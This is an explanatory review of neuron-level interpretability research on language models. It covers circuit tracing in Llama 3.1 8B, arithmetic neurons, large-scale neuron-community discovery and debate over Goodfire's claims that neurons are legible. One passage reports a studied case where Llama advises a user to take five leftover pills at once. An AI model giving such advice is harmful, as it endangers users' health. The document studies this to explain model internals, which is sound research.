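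They also steered a single "say a capital" neuron, neuron 8079 in layer 23, on all 50 questions. On most of them, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". In GPT-2 XL, Huang and colleagues had found no task in which changing one neuron changed the answer. The two results don't conflict, because the models, tasks and interventions were all different, but the Llama result shows that a single neuron can sometimes have a large effect.

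### Describing the whole circuit

The 23 neurons form a clear explanation, but they are only 9 percent of the circuit, and Arora and colleagues chose them because their descriptions made sense. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. A follow-up paper, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), automates the interpretation.

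For each neuron in a circuit, *ADAG* calculates how much each token in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to the score of each likely next token. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and a language model describes each group. On hand-made groups from the Texas circuit, the automated descriptions of inputs predicted the contributions about as well as a human expert's did, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78 respectively. The automated descriptions of outputs predicted them better than the expert's did, with average correlations of 0.81 and 0.65.

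The researchers then ran the full method on the state-capital questions and sorted the neurons into 64 groups. Setting the group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 percent and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. With the group labelled "capital city first token" set to zero, the model answered "Texas" with 93.4 percent probability. Setting most of the other groups to zero had little effect.

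*ADAG* also examines a less artificial behaviour. When a rushed user mentions five leftover pills, Llama sometimes recommends taking all five at once. *ADAG* traces 150 variants of the prompt and sorts the neurons into 20 groups. With the original prompt, 28 percent of responses gave harmful advice. Switching off a group of 13 neurons that respond to "pills" raised this to 88 percent, and doubling the activations of 23 neurons that respond to the word "ridiculous" raised it to 90 percent. Switching off the "pills" neurons also increased the share of incoherent responses from 5 to 21 percent.

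Not every label was reliable. If the label "medication safety deflection" were accurate, switching off that group should have produced more harmful advice, but it eliminated harmful advice instead. An automated label can be useful for suggesting an experiment but too unreliable to replace it.

### Clear roles, poor descriptions

A neuron can have a clear role in a circuit even when its description is useless. Neuron 4140 in layer 17, for example, is one of the most important in the agreement task. Its automated description for the positive pole begins "words indicating qualities or categories". But when Arora and colleagues read the excerpts that activated it most, they found that it responds to plural nouns, as the task requires, in several languages.

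The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and searched for neurons whose attribution depended on the last digit of the answer. For each neuron and digit, they calculated the probability that the neuron's attribution is higher on a random sum whose answer ends in that digit than on one whose answer doesn't. A probability of 0.5 means the neuron's attribution does not distinguish the two groups, and 0 or 1 means it separates them perfectly. For every digit, at least one neuron had a value above 0.9 or below 0.1.

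For answers ending in 1, neuron 10677 in layer 21 reached 0.999 at its negative pole. Its description is about the word "and" before lists. For answers ending in 7, neuron 10436 in layer 28 reached 0.990, also at its negative pole, and its description mentions years such as 2017 and 1797. Both years end in 7, which is a clue, but a reader of either description would be unlikely to guess that the neuron helps with addition.

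A search through so many neurons could turn up matches by chance, so the researchers also looked for neurons that track the remainder when the answer is divided by other numbers. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factors with 10, the values stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. For 2 and 5, they found one strong neuron each. The model therefore seems to have neurons specifically suited to base-10 arithmetic.

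*ADAG* gives one reason descriptions based on text excerpts can miss a neuron's role. In a random sample of Llama's neurons, the eight preceding tokens accounted well for activations only in the first three layers. In later layers, activations depended more on tokens farther back, so the words around a strong activation were less informative.

### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) give a much more detailed account of how neurons add numbers. They gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B ordinary addition problems and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "what month is six months after August?" To answer that question, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months in a circle and might have answered by moving six steps around it.

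The researchers found the part of the residual stream that carries the answer and copied it from one prompt to another. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from the August question into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. Even for month questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, copying into an addition problem produced the correct sum in 63 percent of attempts. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month.

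The addition takes place in the MLP block of layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues looked for those whose output vectors point largely into the part of the residual stream that carries the sum. Only 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons passed their threshold. Every neuron that passed the same test for months, weekdays or hours was among these 28, except one that passed only for hours.

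Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86 percent. Both tests left the rest of the model intact, so they show only that the 28 neurons carry out most of this layer's part in addition.

The neurons represent a sum as positions on several circles. On a circle with period T, the number n lies at an angle of 360° × n / T. The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, the number 14 lies at 144°, along with 4, 24, 34 and every other number ending in 4. On the circle with period 20, it lies at 252°, along with 34 but not 4 or 24. Circles with longer periods narrow down the number further.

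A single circle with period 100 could distinguish all numbers up to 100, but neighbouring numbers would be only 3.6° apart. With period 2, odd and even numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle. When the researchers switched off only the two neurons with period 2, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers, such as an odd number in place of an even one.

One of these two neurons fires for odd sums and the other for even sums. Their output vectors point in almost exactly the same direction in the part of the residual stream that carries the answer, but the second neuron's activation is always negative. The two neurons therefore push the answer in opposite directions, which can't be seen from their output vectors alone.

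The gated design helps neurons combine the two numbers. In neuron 8887, which belongs to the group with period 5, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, such as 15:00. The other factor responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five, such as six or eleven. The neuron multiplies the two, so its activation depends on both numbers. On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons divide the inputs between the gate and the other factor in this way.

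Within each group, the neurons' output vectors point in different directions, and each neuron's activation determines how much it contributes. Only their combined output points to the answer's position on the circle. A good description of one neuron could specify which sums activate it, but explaining the calculation requires describing the group.

Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model converts 14 into February. Their threshold probably missed some neurons with long periods, since most of the lost accuracy was on sums of two large numbers. They tested only one model, and only on questions that count forwards. To search for the neurons, they first had to choose a task and specify that the model would need to represent the starting point, the amount to add and the answer. Arora and colleagues also began with behaviours they already wanted to explain. Neither approach would find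 a group of neurons whose purpose nobody had thought to test.

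## Llama 3.1 8B: groups of neurons found across ten million prompts

To find groups whose purpose nobody has guessed, researchers have to start from the neurons instead of a task, but there are too many possible groups to test one by one. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, which form about 105 billion pairs and about 10³¹ groups of six. Testing every pair on a single prompt would take more than three years at a thousand tests per second.

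Theorists have shown that the problem is hard in general. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that checking every possible circuit to find the smallest "quickly becomes intractable even for modestly sized graphs". *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020), written with biological brains in mind, proves that it is PSPACE-hard to find either the smallest set of neurons that can produce a behaviour alone or the neurons without which the behaviour disappears. Nobody knows an efficient general method for solving PSPACE-hard problems. These results concern the worst case, so shortcuts that don't guarantee the smallest group could still usually work on real models.

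Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) took such a shortcut in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They recorded which neurons mattered most on each of ten million prompts, looked for neurons that often appeared together in these records, and only then tested the resulting groups, which they call communities. *ADAG*, by Arora and colleagues, also groups neurons, but only within circuits for prompts the researchers chose.

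### Neurons that turn up together

Half of the prompts came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical text. Shilov and colleagues added about half a million more to cover code, quiz questions, grammar in other languages and a few other things. They looked only at the last token of each prompt, where the model predicts what comes next, and scored every neuron by

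|h × ∂ log p / ∂h|

where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's top prediction. The score estimates how much log p would change if the activation went to zero. On arithmetic prompts, the 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 included between 61 and 93 percent of the addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found.

For each prompt, the researchers kept the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers, giving 150 neurons and 11,175 pairs. They then counted the prompts on which both neurons in a pair appeared. A neuron that matters on many prompts will often appear alongside unrelated neurons. To correct for this, they converted each count into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the count expected by chance.

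For example, suppose one neuron appears on 1 percent of the ten million prompts and another on 0.1 percent. If they were unrelated, they would share about 100 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 10. A count of 180 would have a z-score of 8, the minimum for a link. Two neurons that each appear on 10 percent of the prompts would share about 100,000 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 315, so a count of 100,180 would have a z-score of only 0.6. A link also requires at least five shared prompts, because a single coincidence between two very rare neurons can have a high z-score.

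The researchers divided the graph formed by these links into groups with the Leiden algorithm, a standard clustering method. A setting called the resolution determines how tightly connected a group has to be. Roughly, two sets of neurons merge if the average z-score of the pairs between them is above the resolution. If two trios have z-scores of 300 within each trio and 40 between them, they form one group at a resolution of 32 and two at 64. At 512, they split into single neurons. No single resolution suits every behaviour, so the researchers used six, from 32 to 1,024, and pooled the results. They kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

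They also removed 17 "always-on" neurons, each of which was among its layer's top five on more than 20 percent of prompts.

### Three tests for a group

Neurons can turn up together without doing anything together, so Shilov and colleagues tested the groups on roughly another ten million prompts. They measured how far an ablation moved the model's predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(t) is the probability of token t in the intact model and q(t) is its probability after the ablation, then

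KL = Σ p(t) × ln( p(t) / q(t) )

The KL divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. Each test sets MLP neurons to zero in some of the layers that contain the group's neurons, and only at the last token.

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | KL divergence required |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the group and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
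| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, swapping them produces a KL divergence of 0.83, enough to count as a disrupted prediction. Changing both to 50% produces a divergence of 0.19, which still counts as preserved. A group can therefore pass the sufficiency test even if the model becomes much less confident.

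The layer necessity test checks whether the prediction depends on the MLP neurons in the chosen layers. If removing nearly all of them barely changed the prediction, keeping a small group would preserve it whatever those neurons did, so the result would not show that the group mattered.

Sufficiency is a much weaker condition here than faithfulness was for Arora and colleagues' circuits. The MLP neurons in other layers and at earlier tokens keep working, so a group only has to stand in for the other neurons in its own layers. Each group can also be tested several times, because the researchers tried every unbroken run in the list of layers it occupies. A group with neurons in twelve layers has 78 such runs.

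### Six neurons after "an"

One group makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel sound after the article "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the intact model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 75 percent. Without the group, the top prediction is "crucial".

The group passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7 percent of which end in "an". The group is therefore specific to "an", but it may not matter every time "an" appears. To check, the researchers sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed on them. They tested six of its neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14.

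Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. If the model had been certain of a token, a divergence that large would mean the token's probability had fallen to 0.7 percent. The probability of the model's original top prediction, which averaged 0.57, changed by 0.42 on average. Removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect.

The six layers contain 86,016 neurons. When the researchers kept only the six neurons and the four always-on neurons and set the rest to zero, the median KL divergence was 0.053, and the top prediction's probability changed by 0.08 on average. With only the four always-on neurons left, the median was 3.15, so the six neurons account for the difference. Surprisingly, removing only the six did more damage than removing every neuron except these ten. This may be because some of the other neurons in these layers raise the probability of the wrong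 words, and the six normally outweigh their effect.

On a small share of the prompts, removing the six made little difference. After "to give you an", for instance, the model can predict "example" from the phrase alone.

Setting neurons to zero can be misleading. Yavuz (2026) showed this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* using two-option questions about capital cities. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. But replacing the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The activations were nearly the same on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant signal that the answer depended on. Yavuz found no sign that they carried information about the particular capital.

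This matters little for the "an" group, because the task requires only a signal that is the same after every "an". It matters more for groups that affect the same word in many unrelated contexts, since they may supply little more than a constant correction.

### Redundancy

None of the six neurons is necessary by itself. Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the group had passed and switched off all other neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones. They then tested all 64 combinations of keeping or switching off the six neurons. The table identifies each neuron by its layer.

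| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the effect when the other five are removed, but those five produce almost all of it without the layer 14 neuron. Even the neurons in layers 5 and 12 work fairly well as a pair. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", meaning that the neurons contribute unequally to the same outcome and several combinations of them are enough to produce it. Anyone who removed these neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

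Other groups are less robust. One group of seven neurons copies a name from earlier in the prompt, such as the filename "Delta.exe" in a text about malware. Removing one of these neurons, neuron 6134 in layer 23, raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Some of the resilience may come from neurons in later layers, which were still working and could have made up for part of the loss. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied this kind of compensation in four models with seven to nine billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect. The researchers examined 81 other directions, including single neurons, that these core neurons could influence and whose output vectors favoured or suppressed words for truth or falsehood. Of these, 52 opposed the core neurons'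 signal in proportion to its strength, so weakening the signal also weakened the opposition, and part of the behaviour survived. For this reason, removing a component can make it look less important than it is, even if no other component does the same job. In the "an" example, though, later layers could not make up for the loss of all six neurons.

Yavuz found a related ambiguity in two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. In three models with one to two billion parameters, Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step into the full question. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer, such as "France", above the correct one. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that between one and eight neurons were enough to cause this change. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets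 with no neurons in common could each cause it. A researcher who found only one of these subsets might have presented it as the model's circuit for that question.

### What the groups do

At a resolution of 256, a total of 5,281 groups passed the three tests on at least ten new prompts each. The language model GPT-5.6 Terra classified each group after reading up to 100 of its prompts, along with Llama's predictions before and after the group was removed. Shilov and colleagues warn that some labels may be wrong or too broad.

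| Behaviour | Share of the prompts these groups explain | Share of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Token suppression | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Sub-word completion | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

A typical group has fewer than ten neurons in two or three layers and does something simple. One promotes "each" when the phrase "each other" is coming, but not in other uses of the word. Another has two neurons in layer 29 that make the word "fraction" less likely. Removing them raised the probability of "fractions" after "we could conceivably give" from 21 to 74 percent.

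Few of the groups handle grammar, but they account for many prompts because rules such as when to use "an" apply so often. Nine neurons in nine layers determine whether the model writes "is" or "are" after "there". Without them, the model continues "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" with "is" instead of "are".

Retrieval and computation, which includes recalling facts, arithmetic and copying from the prompt, is the category closest to what people usually want explained. One group in this category has 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21 and takes part in multiplication, division and unit conversion. The intact model completes "799 = 17 x" with 47, but without this group it gives 43 a higher probability. Groups for retrieval and computation are rare. At this resolution, groups of all kinds explain 5.7 percent of new prompts, and those for retrieval and computation explain about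 one prompt in 600.

Shilov and colleagues speculate that a few neurons become dedicated during training to frequent operations that need an exact answer, such as closing a bracket, because this reduces interference from other functions. They add that their method finds frequent behaviours most easily, so the pattern in the table is weak evidence for this idea.

### One prompt in ten

With all six resolutions combined, the groups explain 10.3 percent of new prompts. A prompt counts as explained if some group passes all three tests in at least one layer, so the contributions of the other 31 layers may still be unexplained. The tests also leave out attention.

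Stricter definitions give lower figures. For 8.7 percent of prompts, a single group passes the tests in at least four layers, and for 3.3 percent, in at least twelve. If groups are limited to 16 neurons, 6.7 percent of prompts have at least one layer explained.

To estimate how often groups pass by chance, the researchers shuffled neurons between groups in a separate run on about a million prompts, keeping each group's size and layers the same. The shuffled groups explained 2.9 percent of prompts, compared with 9.9 percent for the real ones. A shuffled group can still pass if it happens to include a neuron that accounts for most of a layer's effect on a prompt. The gap of seven percentage points is therefore a better measure of what the method discovered than the full 10.3 percent. The baseline applies only to explanations that cover at least one layer, and chance would probably produce far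 fewer that cover twelve.

### The other nine

A group passes only if it is necessary, so a prompt stays unexplained if the model can make the same prediction without the group, as it can after "to give you an". The model may therefore use only a small number of neurons on some of the remaining prompts.

Still, evidence suggests that much of the model's computation cannot be reduced to small groups of neurons. Shilov and colleagues left out the last two layers because attributions there were spread across more neurons, even on single prompts. inneratom-ai found that dense models need between about 14,000 and 286,000 neurons per token, depending on the model, to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Even when few neurons are strongly active, as Tigges and colleagues found in a mixture-of-experts model, the same neurons may not be active together on other prompts.

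Many of the neurons that matter on a prompt may also be hard to sort by meaning. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a pipeline that groups the components behind a prediction by concept. On 100 questions about state capitals, the pipeline placed only 21.6 percent of the neurons in a group, compared with 60.2 percent of the features from transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate MLP blocks. But it started with more than three times as many neurons as features, so it grouped similar numbers of each, 32 neurons and 27 features per question. When asked for the capital of the state containing Burlington, the model's features included a group for Vermont, the intermediate step, but its neurons did not.

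The method also has limits that could hide groups. It considers only the last token, so in "2+5=" it would miss neurons that process the 2 or the 5 where they appear. At each resolution, a neuron can belong to only one group, even if it has several uses. The score ignores the sign of a neuron's effect, so its two poles go into the same group even when they have separate roles.

Facts are especially easy to miss. A link requires five shared prompts, and many facts appear in fewer than five of the ten million. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A small group involved in recalling a fact may therefore fail the necessity test even if the method finds it.

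More text of the same kind would probably add little coverage, since the run on about a million prompts already reached 9.9 percent. Adding eight more resolutions raised coverage only from 10.28 to 10.37 percent. The choice of attribution score mattered far more. In the smaller run, coverage fell to 6.3 percent with the gradient alone and to 2.7 percent with the activation alone, which was slightly worse than for the shuffled groups. The researchers compared eight scores but did not include RelP, which had given Arora and colleagues smaller circuits. A better score, overlapping groups and earlier tokens therefore seem more likely to raise coverage than a larger sample.

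## Goodfire's case that neurons are already legible

Shilov and colleagues could trace about a tenth of Llama's predictions to small groups of neurons. Cammarata, who co-wrote both *Zoom In* and OpenAI's study of GPT-2 XL, is much more optimistic about the neurons themselves. In an October 2026 essay, he argues that most neurons in modern language models have one main job, and that researchers can study them directly without first training a second network to untangle them. He calls this a working hypothesis. In November, Tigges and colleagues published a companion study that tests neurons in one large model.

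Cammarata and the companion study's other researchers work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so stands to gain if people believe models can be understood. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's business doesn't depend on neurons being the right units, though, because it also trains SAEs, including some for Kimi K2 Thinking.

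### A second look at InceptionV1

Cammarata describes superposition as a second principle of learning, in addition to the usual one of grouping related things. If unrelated things shared neurons only because they don't interfere, many groupings would work almost equally well, so we would learn almost nothing from knowing which things share a neuron.

Cammarata now thinks that he and his colleagues misread their early evidence for this. For example, he says the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Olah and colleagues had concluded that the neuron detected cats and cars separately. The check that AISafety.info describes for sleekness would help settle the matter, because a V detector should also respond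 to V shapes that are not part of a cat or a car.

The other example was the clean car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature in those neurons, some later neuron would have to recover it from their combination, and Cammarata reports that none does. He never saw another example and knows of no other published circuit with this structure.

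Cammarata's retraining experiment is stronger evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version with newer architectural improvements, which were meant to help deep layers learn, and kept the model's size and training data the same. In that version, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. If the original neurons had been hard to interpret because the network was too small, these changes should not have helped, since the new network was the same size.

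He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. Where a large network has separate neurons for many kinds of car, a small one has a single neuron for cars in general. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues instead overlapped rare features when they lacked room. The two results may be compatible, because the toy features were mostly independent numbers with nothing in common, so those networks had no coarser concept to represent instead.

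It is less clear how far the experiment's results apply to language models. InceptionV1 sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and its original last layer has 1,024 channels (the equivalent of neurons in an image network), about one per category. A language model has far more to represent. Cammarata also relied on personal judgement to decide whether a neuron was easy to interpret, although anyone can check those judgements by browsing the retrained network.

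### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", which contains them, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but does not contain "iy". The finished neuron might well look polysemantic, because it fires on "iy" in one text and on "do it yourself" in another, but someone who had watched it develop would understand each step.

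The idea first appeared in *Multimodal Neurons* (2021), which Cammarata co-wrote before he had watched any neurons develop during training. He has since retrained the original InceptionV1, including its messy deep layers, and found that even the least legible neurons he could find spread to related features.

Recursive generalization and superposition lead to different predictions about which features share a neuron. Under superposition, the features best suited to sharing are ones that seldom occur together, such as cars and dogs. Under recursive generalization, features that share a neuron are related, so they should often appear in the same texts, as "diy" and "do it yourself" do. The one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied is a hard case for Cammarata, because it is difficult to think of a coarse concept that covers everything its most famous neuron responds to, including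 HTTP requests and Korean text.

Recursive generalization may also explain too much. A researcher can connect almost any two things through a series of plausible steps, so finding such a connection between a trained neuron's responses is weak evidence. A record of how those responses developed during training is better evidence. If Cammarata is right, each new response should be closely related to one the neuron already has. A neuron that acquired two unrelated responses at the same time would be evidence against his view.

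Even if he is right about neurons, superposition may still occur elsewhere in a model. Linsefors also doubts that MLP neurons are in superposition, but expects something like it in the residual stream.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

For language models, Cammarata relies mainly on what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Since the model has about 1.6 million neurons, that last group contains 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

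The contrast with GPT-2 XL, where GPT-4 described only 1.7 percent of neurons well, is smaller than it looks because the two figures measure different things. OpenAI measured the share of neurons whose activations a description could predict to a set standard, while Cammarata measured the share of poles that look coherent to an investigator. A neuron can have one coherent function and still have a description that predicts its activations badly.

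Cammarata acknowledges how much his percentages depend on definitions, mainly on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump, and a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He finds that including weak activations usually adds related things without making the neuron unintelligible.

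Researchers also have to decide what counts as weak. They can look at a fixed percentile of activations or at everything above some fraction of the neuron's maximum. Suppose a neuron fires on one token in 100,000. Its top 1 percent of activations would consist almost entirely of tokens on which it did not really fire, whereas the activations above half its maximum would all be strong. Cammarata is wary of applying a single standard to every neuron. When he considers only strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97 percent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, though his samples are fairly small.

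The audit can also make neurons look less legible than they are. When the *Titanic* neuron seemed to be doing an unrelated job, it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The auditing tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata says that a closer look at apparently unrelated jobs almost always reveals a similar connection.

This correction is reasonable, but it could bias the total. If researchers look closely only at neurons that seem to have several jobs, their corrections can only reduce the number of such neurons. They would need to examine the neurons that seem to have one job just as carefully, since the tool may have missed a second job in some of them.

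Cammarata doesn't put much weight on the exact number. He removed it from a draft, then restored it because early reviewers felt lost without even a rough figure. He regards it as a broad indication of the kind of network this is.

Cammarata also reports similar results for dense models and mixtures of experts, including models with trillions of parameters such as Kimi K3, and refers readers to the companion paper for details. The model in that paper has 35 billion parameters, about one-eightieth as many as Kimi K3, so the evidence for the largest models is still mainly his own report.

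### Zeroing the weakest 92 percent

The companion study is about Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Tigges and colleagues first tested whether the model works without its weaker activations. In each layer, the experts that the router chooses for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. When the researchers kept only the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2 percent to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9 percent.

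The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss starts at 2.0, a rise of 2.9 percent takes it to 2.058, and the typical probability falls from 13.5 to 12.8 percent. That is a small change given how many activations the researchers removed, especially since they removed these from every layer at once and errors in early layers can grow in later ones.

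Other features of the test make it easier to pass. The 320 neurons can differ from token to token, so the model may still need nearly all of its neurons over a long text. Each layer also has a shared expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai, who has since run a similar test on 23 models, points out that Tigges and colleagues left this expert untouched.

Keeping the strongest 7.8 percent of activations is also much less disruptive than keeping a random 7.8 percent. If activations followed a bell curve centred on zero, the strongest 7.8 percent would account for 38 percent of the sum of their squares. Values along arbitrary axes often roughly follow such a curve, so some of the apparent sparsity would appear on any axes. Repeating the test on rotated axes would show how much of it is specific to the neurons.

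An average over many tokens can hide damage to particular skills. One part of the study is about restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, presumably those where g·x and u·x are both negative. Such activations are positive but usually small, because SiLU never falls below −0.28. Discarding small activations would therefore remove most of them, even if reasoning depends on them.

Tigges and colleagues conclude that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If so, a description needs to cover only about 6 percent of a neuron's activations to explain most of what the neuron does.

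### Sorting activations by circuit

A neuron's strongest activations could still come from many unrelated texts. Tigges and colleagues used attribution to trace which earlier neurons drove an activation and which later neurons it affected. They then clustered these small circuits, rather than judging directly whether the texts were related, and called each cluster a mode. Two texts that look unrelated can therefore belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both.

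Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for the vast majority of their causal effect. The others had a few modes. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

This is a harder test than reading a neuron's top excerpts, because even random directions in BERT had top excerpts that looked meaningful, and a shared topic does not guarantee a shared circuit. Clustering can also produce tidy groups from almost any data, so Tigges and colleagues included random directions as a baseline.

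Weighting modes by their causal effect makes the test easier to pass. If one mode accounted for 95 percent of a neuron's effect and five rare modes shared the rest, the neuron would count as having mostly one job. That is the right answer for most purposes, but a safety researcher may be looking for behaviour that appears in one of the rare modes.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

The descriptions came from research agents, which are language models that can run their own experiments. An agent can form a guess about a neuron and test it, whereas Transluce's explainer worked only from a list of excerpts. Tigges and colleagues then gave each description to another model, the judge, to see what that model could predict from it.

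The judge first predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the comparison passages were random text. Random text makes this easy because it is seldom close to the neuron's subject. The description "places in the American West" would separate a Colorado neuron's passages from random ones almost as well as "Colorado" would. Passages about Wyoming would better test which description is right.

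An accuracy of 95 percent would also be less impressive on ordinary text, where most neurons are inactive most of the time. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 100, and the judge misclassifies 5 percent of the passages in which the neuron fires and 5 percent of the rest. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires, but it would also pick out 495 of the other 9,900. Only about one in six of its positive predictions would be correct.

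The next test was simulation. The judge predicted the neuron's activation on each token, and Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the damage from switching off the neuron these predictions could repair. Let R be the amount of damage that the simulated activations repair and R_max the most that the test could repair. The score is

recovered share = R / R_max

and it came to 73 percent. This is a demanding measure, similar to OpenAI's ablation scoring. A high correlation is not enough, because the predicted activations must also have the right size.

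Dividing by R_max instead of the full damage raises the score, however. If R_max were 80 percent of the full damage, repairing 73 percent of R_max would mean repairing only 58 percent of the damage. The test also uses only text on which the neuron fires strongly. The judge has to work out where in that text the neuron fires, but a description's score doesn't fall if it wrongly predicts activity in other kinds of text.

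Finally, the judge used the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A vague description would probably not be enough for this, but an incomplete one could be. The judge needs to know only one thing that excites the neuron, and can then pack a short text with triggers that ordinary prose spreads out. A description that mentioned Colorado but left out tornadoes could pass easily. It would also lose little on the other two tests, because tornado passages are rare among the neuron's strong activations.

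### What counts as one job

Critics can object that the number of jobs a neuron has depends on the method used to count them. A Transluce-style description gives the neuron for American college towns in Llama 3.1 8B one meaning, while NeuronScope gives it three. Analyzing circuits does not remove the problem. The "John" neuron promotes the same token in text about password cracking and in text about the New Testament, though different neurons presumably drive it in each case. A clustering method would find two modes if it gave more weight to the neuron's inputs, but one if it gave more weight to its effects.

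Cammarata answers that such decisions matter little. He cares much less about whether similar idioms in two languages are grouped together than about why they share a neuron. If they share it because they are related, a researcher can understand the neuron whether they are counted as one or two. This is a good reply for someone trying to understand a particular neuron, but it does less to support the 90 percent figure, which readers will naturally compare with other percentages.

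Shone and Dunlap counted only what a neuron adds to the model's output at a given moment. By that standard, they found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

### Which texts the neurons were tested on

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but asks what the prompts and documents behind it contained. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems that nobody has seen yet, so an explanation has to hold on unfamiliar text. The post proposes a simple standard: an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than we could learn by reading the prompt.

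It also suggests texts on which neurons might behave differently:

- sequences generated by a random process, whose pattern the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- nonsense made of random words and phrases
- rare tokens and sequences that are known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in the later stages of training
- malicious prompts, including those designed to get around a model's safeguards

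The concern is well founded, because BERT's units seemed to mean something different in each collection of text. Goodfire's corpus of 10 billion tokens gives some protection, since a larger corpus will usually contain more kinds of text. The writing test also goes beyond the corpus, but only to text that the description already suggests. Neither would reliably reveal that a neuron responds to a kind of text missing from the corpus.

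### From neurons to behaviour

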